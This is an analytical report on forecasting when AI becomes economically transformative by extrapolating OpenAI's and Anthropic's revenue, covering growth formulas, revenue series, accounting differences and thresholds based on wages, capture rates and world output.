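# Projecting AI company revenue forward to a date of transformative economic impact

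## How a revenue curve becomes a forecast date

Revenue extrapolation is a method for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy. A forecaster takes the yearly revenue of AI companies, assumes a growth rate, and calculates when revenue will be so large that AI must have changed most of economic life by then. The companies that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and has grown faster since.

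The whole inference fits on one line:

$200 billion a year × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ $146 trillion a year

If AI revenue started at almost $200 billion a year and tripled every year, within six years it would exceed the world economy's current output of about $118 trillion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) made this calculation for the research institute Epoch AI in August 2026, using an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of the market for generative AI (software that produces text, code and images). The paper warns that the result follows only "very naively" and is not a reasonable forecast. It concludes that within six years, either AI revenue will stop growing at this pace or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

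To turn a revenue curve into a date, a forecaster has to choose a revenue series to start from, a path for its growth, and a threshold that marks transformative economic impact.

### The formula

Suppose revenue grows by the same factor every year. After `t` years it has risen from `R0` to `R0 × g^t`. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for `t` gives

`t = ln(R*/R0) / ln(g)`

Here `R0` is yearly AI revenue at the start, and `R*` is the threshold, the yearly AI revenue that the forecaster takes to show that AI has become transformative. The number of years until revenue crosses that threshold is `t`. The growth multiple `g` is the factor by which revenue rises in a year, so `g = 3` (or "3x") means that it triples. The natural logarithm, `ln`, turns repeated multiplication into addition, so dividing one logarithm by another gives the number of years.

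If revenue starts at $200 billion a year and the threshold is $20 trillion a year, the ratio `R*/R0` is 100. If revenue triples each year, reaching the threshold takes ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10 = 4.2 years. Counting from August 2026, revenue would cross it in late 2030. With world output as the threshold, the ratio is about 590 and the wait is 5.8 years.

Only the logarithm of the threshold enters the formula, so even a large error in the threshold shifts the forecast date only modestly if growth is fast. Making `R*` ten times larger adds `ln(10)/ln(g)` years, whatever the starting revenue. At 3x annual growth that is 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years. At 10x it is exactly one year, because revenue grows tenfold in that time. A tenfold error in the starting revenue shifts the date by the same amount.

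An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date more when growth is slow. Mature technology giants grow 20–30% a year, according to You and Bye. At 30% a year (a growth multiple of 1.3), a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by almost nine years. The table shows how many years revenue takes to grow from $200 billion to $1 trillion, $10 trillion and the whole of world output.

| Revenue threshold | 1.3x a year | 2x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
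|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| $10 trillion | 14.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| $118 trillion | 24.3 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

If a forecaster expects revenue to grow 3x a year and sets the threshold at $1 trillion when it should have been $10 trillion, the forecast date will be about two years too early. If the $10 trillion threshold is right but revenue grows 1.3x a year instead of the expected 3x, the date will be eleven years too early. The formula also assumes that `g` never changes. A forecaster who expects growth to slow has to apply the formula one year at a time, with a smaller `g` each year, and the resulting date depends heavily on how fast `g` falls.

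Most of the increase in exponential growth comes at the end. On the 3x path, AI revenue reaches $16 trillion after four years, about a seventh of today's world output, and $49 trillion, or 41%, after five. After six years it reaches 123% of today's output, which is impossible unless the world economy has also grown a good deal by then. This is one reason why forecasters who want a usable date set their threshold well below world output.

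### Run rate, booked revenue and world output

AI companies publish two kinds of revenue figure that a forecast could start from, and the two can differ widely. Booked revenue is what a company has recognised in its accounts for a completed period, such as a quarter or a year. Run rate is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12.

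Anthropic gave a more exact formula for its run rate in the filing for its stock-market listing. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. The result was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Booked revenue for the quarter that ended a month earlier was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Both figures can be accurate because the run rate is more recent and the company was growing quickly, though an unusually strong month would also raise the run rate. Anthropic cautioned in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can swing it.

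If a company's sales grow steadily at 3x a year, its booked revenue for the year is only 61% of its year-end run rate, because sales were lower earlier in the year. A forecaster who tracks run rate will therefore see the company cross a revenue threshold about five and a half months before one who relies on yearly accounts. That difference matters much more in a three-year forecast than in a twenty-year one.

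The same mismatch arises when the threshold comes from national statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a total for a whole year, so comparing a run rate with it compares one month multiplied by twelve with twelve actual months. World GDP in 2025 was $118.35 trillion in current US dollars, 6% more than in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). If GDP keeps rising at 6% a year while AI revenue triples each year, AI revenue will take about four months longer to catch up than if GDP stayed flat.

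GDP and revenue also measure different things. GDP is the sum of the value that producers add, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Value added is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. An AI company that sells $10 of service and pays $6 to rent computing power has $10 of revenue but has added only $4 of value. AI revenue equal to world GDP would therefore not mean that AI companies produced everything in the world. You and Bye leave aside the exact relation between revenue and GDP, and claim only that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect. That is enough for a comparison of scale, but a forecaster making a claim about GDP would need to work out the relation.

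### What forecasters mean by transformative AI

Transformative AI, broadly defined, is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That definition is too vague to attach a date to, so forecasters have replaced it with several more precise ones.

One of them concerns the growth of the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in world output of about 20–30% a year. Her colleague Davidson (2021) quotes this definition in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and notes that it means growth roughly ten times faster than today's. His own term, "explosive growth", means growth above 30% a year. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three. Cotra's definition covers all output, including food and buildings,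 and doesn't specify how much of the gain goes to AI companies.

Other forecasters look at the size of AI's contribution and ask when it will reach a fifth of US GDP, or around $6 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue could be much smaller, because their customers keep part of the value. The difference depends on the capture rate, the share of the value created by AI that AI companies receive as revenue.

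Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts the full automation of remotable work, meaning work that people can do entirely on a computer from home. The $20 trillion in the worked example above is his rough estimate of the yearly pay for such work worldwide.

These events could come many years apart. Suppose that AI grows to a fifth of US GDP gradually, over twenty years, while the rest of the economy stays the same. This adds about 1.1 percentage points to yearly growth, well below Cotra's range. If AI's contribution instead triples every year until it reaches a fifth, the economy grows by about 15% in the final year. AI's share ends up the same in both cases, but the growth rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Automating all remotable work would likewise leave human staff on building sites and hospital wards, and Erdil expects growth to accelerate only after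 AI has automated much of the economy.

Some forecasters try to date an earlier event inside a single company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could be in use for some time before it had a visible effect on GDP. Others use the word "transformative" more loosely. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) apply it to a scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. This scenario has slower growth than Cotra's definition requires and much less automation than Erdil's. Two forecasters who both expect "transformative AI by 2030" may therefore be predicting different events, and each needs a different revenue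 threshold.

### Why forecasters turn to revenue

Erdil argues for using revenue because the alternatives are worse. He says people who expect AI to automate most work soon are extrapolating some trend and should say which one. No benchmark (a standard test of AI models) measures how close AI is to automating remote work. The share of US income that goes to workers is more relevant, but its trend would put automation a century or more away. He concludes that revenue trends are "probably the most reliable to look at", and he prefers the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because the company reports every quarter and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI.

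Revenue also has some advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark has a top score, and once models come near it, the test can no longer show improvement. Revenue has no such limit until it becomes large relative to the economy. Researchers choose a benchmark's tasks in advance, whereas customers bring whatever work they actually have, including its missing files and unclear instructions. The world spends almost $10 billion a month on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to You and Bye. Some of that money surely goes on experiments that buyers will abandon, but a firm that renews its subscription has judged the models useful enough to keep paying for.

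Revenue is a result of AI progress and also helps cause it. AI companies spend revenue, and the investment it attracts, on computing power to train better models, which bring in more revenue.

Still, revenue can rise because models have improved or because more people have started to use existing models, and the total does not separate the two. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project combines revenue with two other measures in its forecast: the length of coding task that an AI can complete, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It gives the most weight to coding uplift because it finds the level that would mark an Automated Coder easier to judge for uplift than for revenue. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability.

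Some critics reject the method altogether. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a joke chart in *The Economist* that extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to predict when a fourteen-bladed one would arrive. The essay argues that a chart of AI revenue cannot show whether the line will keep rising, level out or crash, and that extending a trend without a causal explanation is mysticism. It is right about charts, but the more careful forecasters do offer causes, namely models that keep improving and revenue that pays for more computing power. The disagreement is therefore about how long those causes will last.

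Critics also call the forecast circular. If only transformative AI could bring in $10 trillion a year, then anyone who doubts that it will arrive by 2030 must already doubt that revenue will reach $10 trillion by then, and extending the line on a chart gives them no new reason to change their mind. This criticism is fair for the endpoint, but it doesn't apply to the growth observed so far, which forecasters can measure without assuming anything about the endpoint. Each further year of tripling should change doubters' views somewhat, because believers expected it and doubters did not.

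The basic worry is that no company or industry has kept up such a rate to anything like the size these thresholds require. You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100% a year, let alone 200%. Anthropic's growth already shows signs of slowing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), although its revenue still rose 47% in that quarter, which would compound to more than 4x over a year. Anthropic itself has warned investors that the growth of its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Erdil uses the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average through the 1990s and reached $800 billion in 2000. In the quarter-century since, it has doubled at most twice more, after inflation.

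## The revenue record and the choice of series

Until late October 2026, anyone extrapolating AI revenue had to use run rates that the companies had given to investors and journalists. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public, then made audited accounts available. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the figures to the end of September.

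OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and has since put the listing off until 2027. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 revenue public, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* therefore treats that figure as reported rather than filed. The evidence for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026 is weaker still, because The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person who knew what OpenAI had told investors.

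### The record since 2023

The table gives both companies' revenue in billions of dollars. Run rates are for the end of the period unless the table gives another date. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from other reported figures.

| Period | Anthropic, booked | OpenAI, booked | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, run rate | Both, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.041 | – | – | – | 2.1 |
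| 2024 | 0.386 | – | 1 | 5.5* | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 13.07 | 9 | 21* | 30 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73* | – | over 27* | – | 55 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 6.7* | 47 (late May) | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 10 | 65 (end of July) | over 40 (August), 50 (end of September) | 105 (August) |
| Q4 2026 so far | – | – | 81 (end of October) | 50 (end of November) | 131* |

Anthropic's yearly figures appear in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and its second-quarter and nine-month revenue appears in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Most of the run rates up to August come from You and Bye. Their combined series grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 7.5x from January to August 2026. Anthropic's booked revenue grew faster, by 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025, but from a much smaller base.

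The filing can also be used to check earlier run rates. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May, and the company booked $11.56 billion for that quarter, or about $46 billion a year. The press reported a run rate of $65 billion for the end of July, which is consistent with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic's run rates therefore seem reliable enough to use for years without quarterly accounts. The evidence for OpenAI's run rates is similar but weaker. Its reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year, close to its August run rate.

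### What the quarters show

Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 35, and 47% a quarter would multiply it by about 4.7. Even the third-quarter rate is faster than the annual tripling that most extrapolations assume.

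Growth looks weaker in dollar terms. Anthropic added $2.7 billion of quarterly revenue in the first quarter, $6.8 billion in the second and $5.4 billion in the third. When growth is exponential, each increase is larger than the one before, so the smaller third-quarter increase means that revenue has fallen below its earlier trend. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have reached $28 billion that quarter instead of $17 billion.

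Price cuts explain only a little of the gap. According to Nolan, contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to 52%. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a summer when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were strong. The slowdown could also be an early sign of a ceiling on demand.

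Year-on-year growth hides this slowdown. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times its level a year earlier, but that ratio combines growth over four quarters, including the exceptionally fast growth in the first and second quarters of 2026.

Growth has probably slowed further since. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was 19% above its average pace in the third quarter, which was centered on mid-August. A rise of 19% in about two months is equivalent to growth of roughly 2.9x a year. To grow 47% again in the fourth quarter, Anthropic would need to book about $24.9 billion. It booked close to $6.8 billion in October, so it would have to average more than $9 billion a month in November and December.

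OpenAI's path was almost the reverse, with a strong summer and a flat autumn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost tripled in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

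OpenAI nonetheless expects its revenue to triple, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. That would require an average run rate of $105 billion across 2027, more than double November's.

Investors were more optimistic about Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, more than any company before it. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price clearly expect much more growth, but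 they were looking at the same revenue record as everyone else, so the valuation adds little independent evidence. The listing matters to forecasters mainly because Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter.

### Gross and net booking

The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because the companies account differently for sales through cloud platforms. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

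Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Under gross booking, the AI company records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. Under net booking, it records $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic books these sales gross and OpenAI books them net, according to You and Bye, so adding their revenues together mixes two methods.

The filing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies and other resellers rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. They are part of its $3.2 billion in sales and marketing expenses, so they total between $2.7 billion and $3.2 billion. Subtracting them from the half-year's revenue of $16.29 billion lowers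 it by 17–20%.

In a forecast that assumes revenue triples each year, a starting figure 17–20% lower delays the date by only about two months. The effect on measured growth is also modest. Anthropic's first-half revenue grew 14-fold in a year on a gross basis and would have grown 11.7- to 13-fold on a net basis.

Mixing the two methods within one company's series does more damage. In late September, a figure of $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's run rate. The correct figure on OpenAI's usual basis was about $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker reports that the difference was revenue taken in by OpenAI's partners. A forecaster who compared the $70 billion with August's $40 billion would have concluded that OpenAI had grown 75% in under two months, when actual growth was closer to 25%.

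### Five series to choose from

A single company's accounts are the cleanest data because they follow one set of rules and nobody has to estimate anything. However, they leave out every rival, and revenue from customers won from a rival appears as growth even when the industry's total revenue hasn't risen.

Anthropic's own record shows how large this effect can be. At the start of 2025 it had 15% of the two companies' combined run rate. A year later it had 30%, and by August 2026 it had 62%. Over those nineteen months its run rate rose 65-fold, which breaks down as follows:

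65 ≈ 16 (growth of the combined total) × 4 (growth of Anthropic's share)

The first factor could in principle keep rising for years, but the second, Anthropic's share, can't exceed 100%. Even if Anthropic took all of OpenAI's customers tomorrow, its revenue would rise by a factor of only 1.6. Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue curve implicitly assumes that its share will keep quadrupling.

Shares can also move the other way. Freedom Bunker cites data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of business spending there, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and later fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the swings are probably smaller in the market at large, but they are still a reason to give little weight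 to a single company's good or bad quarter.

There is also some doubt about how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from ordinary use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points to distillation, in which other developers pay for Claude's output like any other customer and train their own models on it. Anthropic is trying to restrict the practice, and its amended filing gave no detail on how much revenue depends on it.

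A series that tracks **the leading company at each date** follows OpenAI until the spring of 2026 and Anthropic afterwards. It leaves out Anthropic's growth from almost nothing, and in 2025 it grew 3.8x, while Anthropic alone grew 9x. Its weakness is that when the lead changes, it takes on the new leader's growth, including the part that came from taking business from the old leader. Between January and August 2026, the leader's run rate tripled, from OpenAI's $21 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion, while OpenAI's own run rate only about doubled. The series also omits the second-largest company's revenue, which was over $40 billion in August.

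You and Bye combine the revenue of the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a customer who switches between them lowers one company's revenue and raises the other's but barely changes the total. In the third quarter, for example, headlines contrasted a slowing Anthropic with a recovering OpenAI, yet both grew by almost 50%. Their combined revenue also grew by almost 50%, to $27 billion.

Besides mixing gross and net booking, the combined series leaves out much of the market. In August the two companies' $105 billion was a little over half of all spending on generative AI, according to an Exponential View estimate that You and Bye cite. The two could therefore still grow by taking business from Google and others, which would appear in the combined series as industry growth. Such gains could raise the series by at most a factor of about two.

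**The whole generative AI market.** Exponential View estimated the market's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Its estimate removes double counting, which arises because many AI companies sell to one another. For example, if a company charges a programmer $20 a month for a coding tool and pays $12 of it to Anthropic for the model, the two companies report $32 of revenue between them, although the programmer has spent only $20.

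The remaining series comes closest to measuring everything that people pay for AI, which is what a revenue threshold is about, but it is also the least certain of the five. You and Bye note that no dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had a run rate above $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Most of the $70 billion or more that those two did not earn must therefore belong to companies with other businesses, or to sellers of products built on someone else's model. For companies with other businesses, outsiders have to guess how much of their sales to credit to AI. The series also has almost no history. The figures "about $175 billion" in June and "approaching $200 billion" in August are too vague and too close together to yield a growth rate.

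**Nvidia.** Nvidia's chip sales measure what AI developers spend, including developers that don't disclose their AI revenue. They omit purchases of other companies' chips. Anthropic, for example, also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Adding Nvidia's revenue to the AI companies' revenue would count some money twice, since a dollar that a customer pays to Anthropic can pass to a cloud company and then to Nvidia.

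The bigger difficulty is that spending on chips and revenue from customers grow at different speeds. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. A supplier's accounts would have shown only the slower growth. Less than a third of that computing served paying customers, and most of the rest went to training and research, which developers pay for in the hope of future sales. Nvidia's revenue can therefore rise before AI revenue does, and on expectations that turn out to be wrong.

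### The same threshold from each series

The table compares the five series against a threshold of $2 trillion a year, leaving aside whether AI would be transformative at that level. The middle columns extend each series at its average pace from the start of 2025 to August 2026. The last column applies the same 3x growth to all five, so that only the starting level differs. The Nvidia row is only an illustration and assumes annual sales of $400 billion, doubling each year.

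| Series | Starting level, 2026 | Own growth multiple | $2 trillion at own growth | $2 trillion at 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | $40 billion | 3.4x | October 2029 | March 2030 |
| Anthropic alone | $65 billion | 14x | November 2027 | September 2029 |
| Leading company | $65 billion | 4.8x | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| Both combined | $105 billion | 5.6x | May 2028 | April 2029 |
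| Whole market | $175 billion | – | – | September 2028 |
| Nvidia (illustration) | $400 billion | 2x | December 2028 | February 2028 |

Two of these dates contradict each other. Anthropic alone reaches $2 trillion in November 2027, but Anthropic and OpenAI together do not reach it until May 2028. The combined line is at only about $1 trillion in November 2027, and Anthropic's line overtakes it at the beginning of that year. Anthropic cannot earn more than the two companies together, so at least one extrapolation must be wrong. Anthropic's is more likely to be wrong because it relies on the company's share continuing to grow.

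If all four revenue series grow at the same 3x rate, the choice among them moves the date by a year and a half, from September 2028 for the whole market to March 2030 for OpenAI. Nvidia doesn't quite belong in that comparison, because its revenue reflects spending on chips rather than revenue from AI. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If that ratio held for the industry, AI revenue of $2 trillion would correspond to less than $1 trillion of spending on computing, and chips are only part of that spending. A forecaster who uses Nvidia's revenue therefore has to convert the threshold first, using a ratio that can change quickly. Anthropic's was only $0.40 in early 2025.

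The combined series is the best of the five for measuring growth, because it has several years of history and its total doesn't change when revenue moves from one of the two leaders to the other. The whole market is the better starting level, because a threshold for transformative AI concerns the revenue of the industry, not of two companies. Applying the combined series' 5.6x growth to the market's $175 billion gives a date of November 2027. This assumes that the rest of the market has been growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems generous.

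### The fitting window

After choosing a series, a forecaster must still choose which period of it to measure. The next table shows different choices for the combined series. The first three rows start from August's $105 billion, and the last starts from $131 billion, the sum of the October and November figures.

| Stretch used to measure growth | Growth multiple | $2 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
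| 2024 | 3.1x | March 2029 |
| 2025 | 4.7x | July 2028 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5x | January 2028 |
| August to October 2026 | 2.4x–2.9x | between May and November 2029 |

Extrapolating the latest trend in August 2026 would have given a date of January 2028. Using the same method in early December, with fewer than four months of new data, would have moved the date more than a year later, into 2029.

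Short windows also magnify small errors. The last row gives a range because the $105 billion adds Anthropic's figure from the end of July to OpenAI's from August. Dating the sum to the end of July gives growth of 2.4x a year, and dating it to the middle of August gives 2.9x. This two-week uncertainty in the data makes the forecast uncertain by six months. You and Bye give a similar warning about their own observation that growth was slowing within 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but they consider the dates and amounts too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

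Longer windows smooth out these errors but react late, and twelve-month revenue is the extreme case. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, as thezvi notes, and almost half of it came in the last three months. Using that $35 billion as the company's current revenue, instead of October's $81 billion run rate, would push the forecast back by nine months even at 3x growth. At the other extreme, OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of September and the end of November, so a line through those two points has a growth multiple of 1 and never reaches $2 trillion.

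## What level of revenue would show that AI is transformative

The $2 trillion threshold in the last two tables is one of several that forecasters use. Some start from the wages of the workers AI would replace and estimate what share of that value AI companies would keep. Others pick a round fraction of world output. Their thresholds range from about $600 billion to $24 trillion a year.

### Pay for remotable work

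Erdil derives his $20 trillion threshold from US wages:

US GDP of about $26.8 trillion × 60% × 46% ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying US wages for these jobs by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because these jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

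That last step is a judgment, and it implies that remotable pay outside the US, relative to GDP, is a little over half the US level. Adjusting downward is at least the right direction, because Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, applied their classification of jobs to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies have a lower share of remotable jobs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gets a similar total by assuming that remote-compatible tasks account for 20% of a world GDP of about $110 trillion, or $22 trillion. Both figures depend on guesses about poorer countries, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

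The 46% also comes from Dingel and Neiman. They sorted US occupations by whether someone could do the whole job at home, and found that 37% of jobs qualified. These jobs pay more than average, so their share of wages is higher. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the two economists regard 37% as an upper bound.

The estimates of the share of jobs that can be done at home were meant to show who could work through a lockdown, not what AI could do. A job can be remotable and still hard to automate, and many on-site jobs include hours of paperwork that AI could take over. CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, a summary of the research, also warns that the shares do not translate easily into output, because remote and on-site jobs depend on each other. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little without builders.

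Using the whole wage bill as a revenue threshold assumes that AI companies would collect everything the workers used to earn. Erdil has a reason to expect something close to that at first. He thinks AI that can do all remote work will initially need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, so it would not be much cheaper than they are. In April 2025 he estimated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent, roughly world GDP per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared.

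### The share that AI companies keep

If customers keep part of the value, the same event shows up at a lower revenue:

revenue threshold = value created × capture rate

At a capture rate of 10%, automating $20 trillion of remotable work would bring AI companies $2 trillion a year. An AI contribution of $6 trillion, a fifth of US GDP, would bring them $600 billion. The table applies four capture rates to both events. Its last column gives market conditions that would plausibly lead to each rate.

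| Capture rate | All remotable work | A fifth of US GDP | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 trillion | $0.18 trillion | Many interchangeable models and cheap computing |
| 10% | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | Several close rivals and a lot of free use |
| 30% | $6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | A few leading companies and scarce computing |
| 100% | $20 trillion | $6 trillion | One supplier that charges the full wage, or AI that costs as much to run as a worker |

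The best evidence for a rate near 10% comes from a survey of consumers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They offered each person a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay.

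The paper compares this American surplus of $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025. Revenue is then 14.2/(14.2 + 172), or about 8%, of the total value. The true American share must be lower, because the revenue figure includes other countries. Slides by one of the economists, Collis, give a similar result for 2024, with a surplus of $97 billion and US revenue of about $7 billion.

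These estimates depend heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, while the median user would have accepted about $11. If everyone valued AI at the median, the surplus would be only $16 billion and the capture rate would be nearly half. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but here it depends on hypothetical answers about large sums. The revenue figure is also uncertain because it comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner.

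The survey also asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Someone who would need $124 to give up all of them might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini for a few dollars, so no single company could charge close to $124. This is a good reason to expect a low capture rate as long as several companies offer similar models.

Businesses may be different. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dylan Patel*, that most of the value still goes to users. He cites Meta and the trading firm Jane Street, which he thinks make far more from AI models than the AI companies do. He doesn't put a number on the share, but he estimates that computing costs AI companies $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. His estimates are unaudited, but if they are roughly right, competition has not yet pushed prices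 down to cost. They also suggest that revenue per chip has risen since Erdil wrote.

Today's revenue gives a rough check on the lowest rate, 3%. If sellers capture only 3% of the value AI creates, a generative AI market of almost $200 billion a year implies $6.7 trillion of value, or 5.6% of world output. Most of that revenue was added in the past two years, so if all the value counted towards GDP, AI would have raised world growth by nearly three percentage points a year, which would be easy to notice. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, but when a business benefits from AI, the gain should mostly appear as higher output or lower costs. A 3% rate therefore looks too low for business customers today, though competition could still push the rate down to that level.

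Forecasters sometimes cite *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) to support very low capture rates. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology in the US between 1948 and 2001. In his central estimate, they keep 7% in the first year, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them. But he was measuring excess profit, meaning profit beyond a normal return on investment, which is much smaller than revenue.

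Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a customer, sells for $30, and costs $28 to provide, including a normal return for investors. The capture rate is 30%. The excess profit is $2 out of a net benefit of $72, or just under 3%. So Nordhaus's finding is compatible with a capture rate of 30%, and a forecaster who uses his figure as a capture rate will set the revenue threshold far too low.

His explanation for the low figure is still useful. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which is why online encyclopedias could undercut *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Drug companies keep more of the value of their inventions because patents protect them. An AI model is also cheap to copy, but the computing power needed to run it costs money, which sets a lower limit on prices.

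The capture rate can also change. If it rose from 5% to 10%, revenue would double without AI becoming any more useful. The rate may already be rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year, while OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled over about the same period. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's total includes business and foreign customers.

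### Shares of world output

The simplest method is to pick a percentage of world GDP as the threshold. World GDP is $118 trillion, so 1% is $1.2 trillion, 10% is $12 trillion and 20% is $24 trillion. The generative AI market is now about 0.17% of world GDP. These percentages measure the industry's size, so a forecaster still has to argue that a given size implies transformation.

That argument is weak for 1%. The internet companies in Erdil's comparison now earn several trillion dollars a year, yet world growth never came near 20%. A few occupations could also account for a large part of the $1.2 trillion. FutureSearch's *OpenBrain revenue appendix* puts US pay at $229 billion a year for software engineers and $118 billion for customer support staff. The total, $347 billion, is well above what the world now spends on generative AI.

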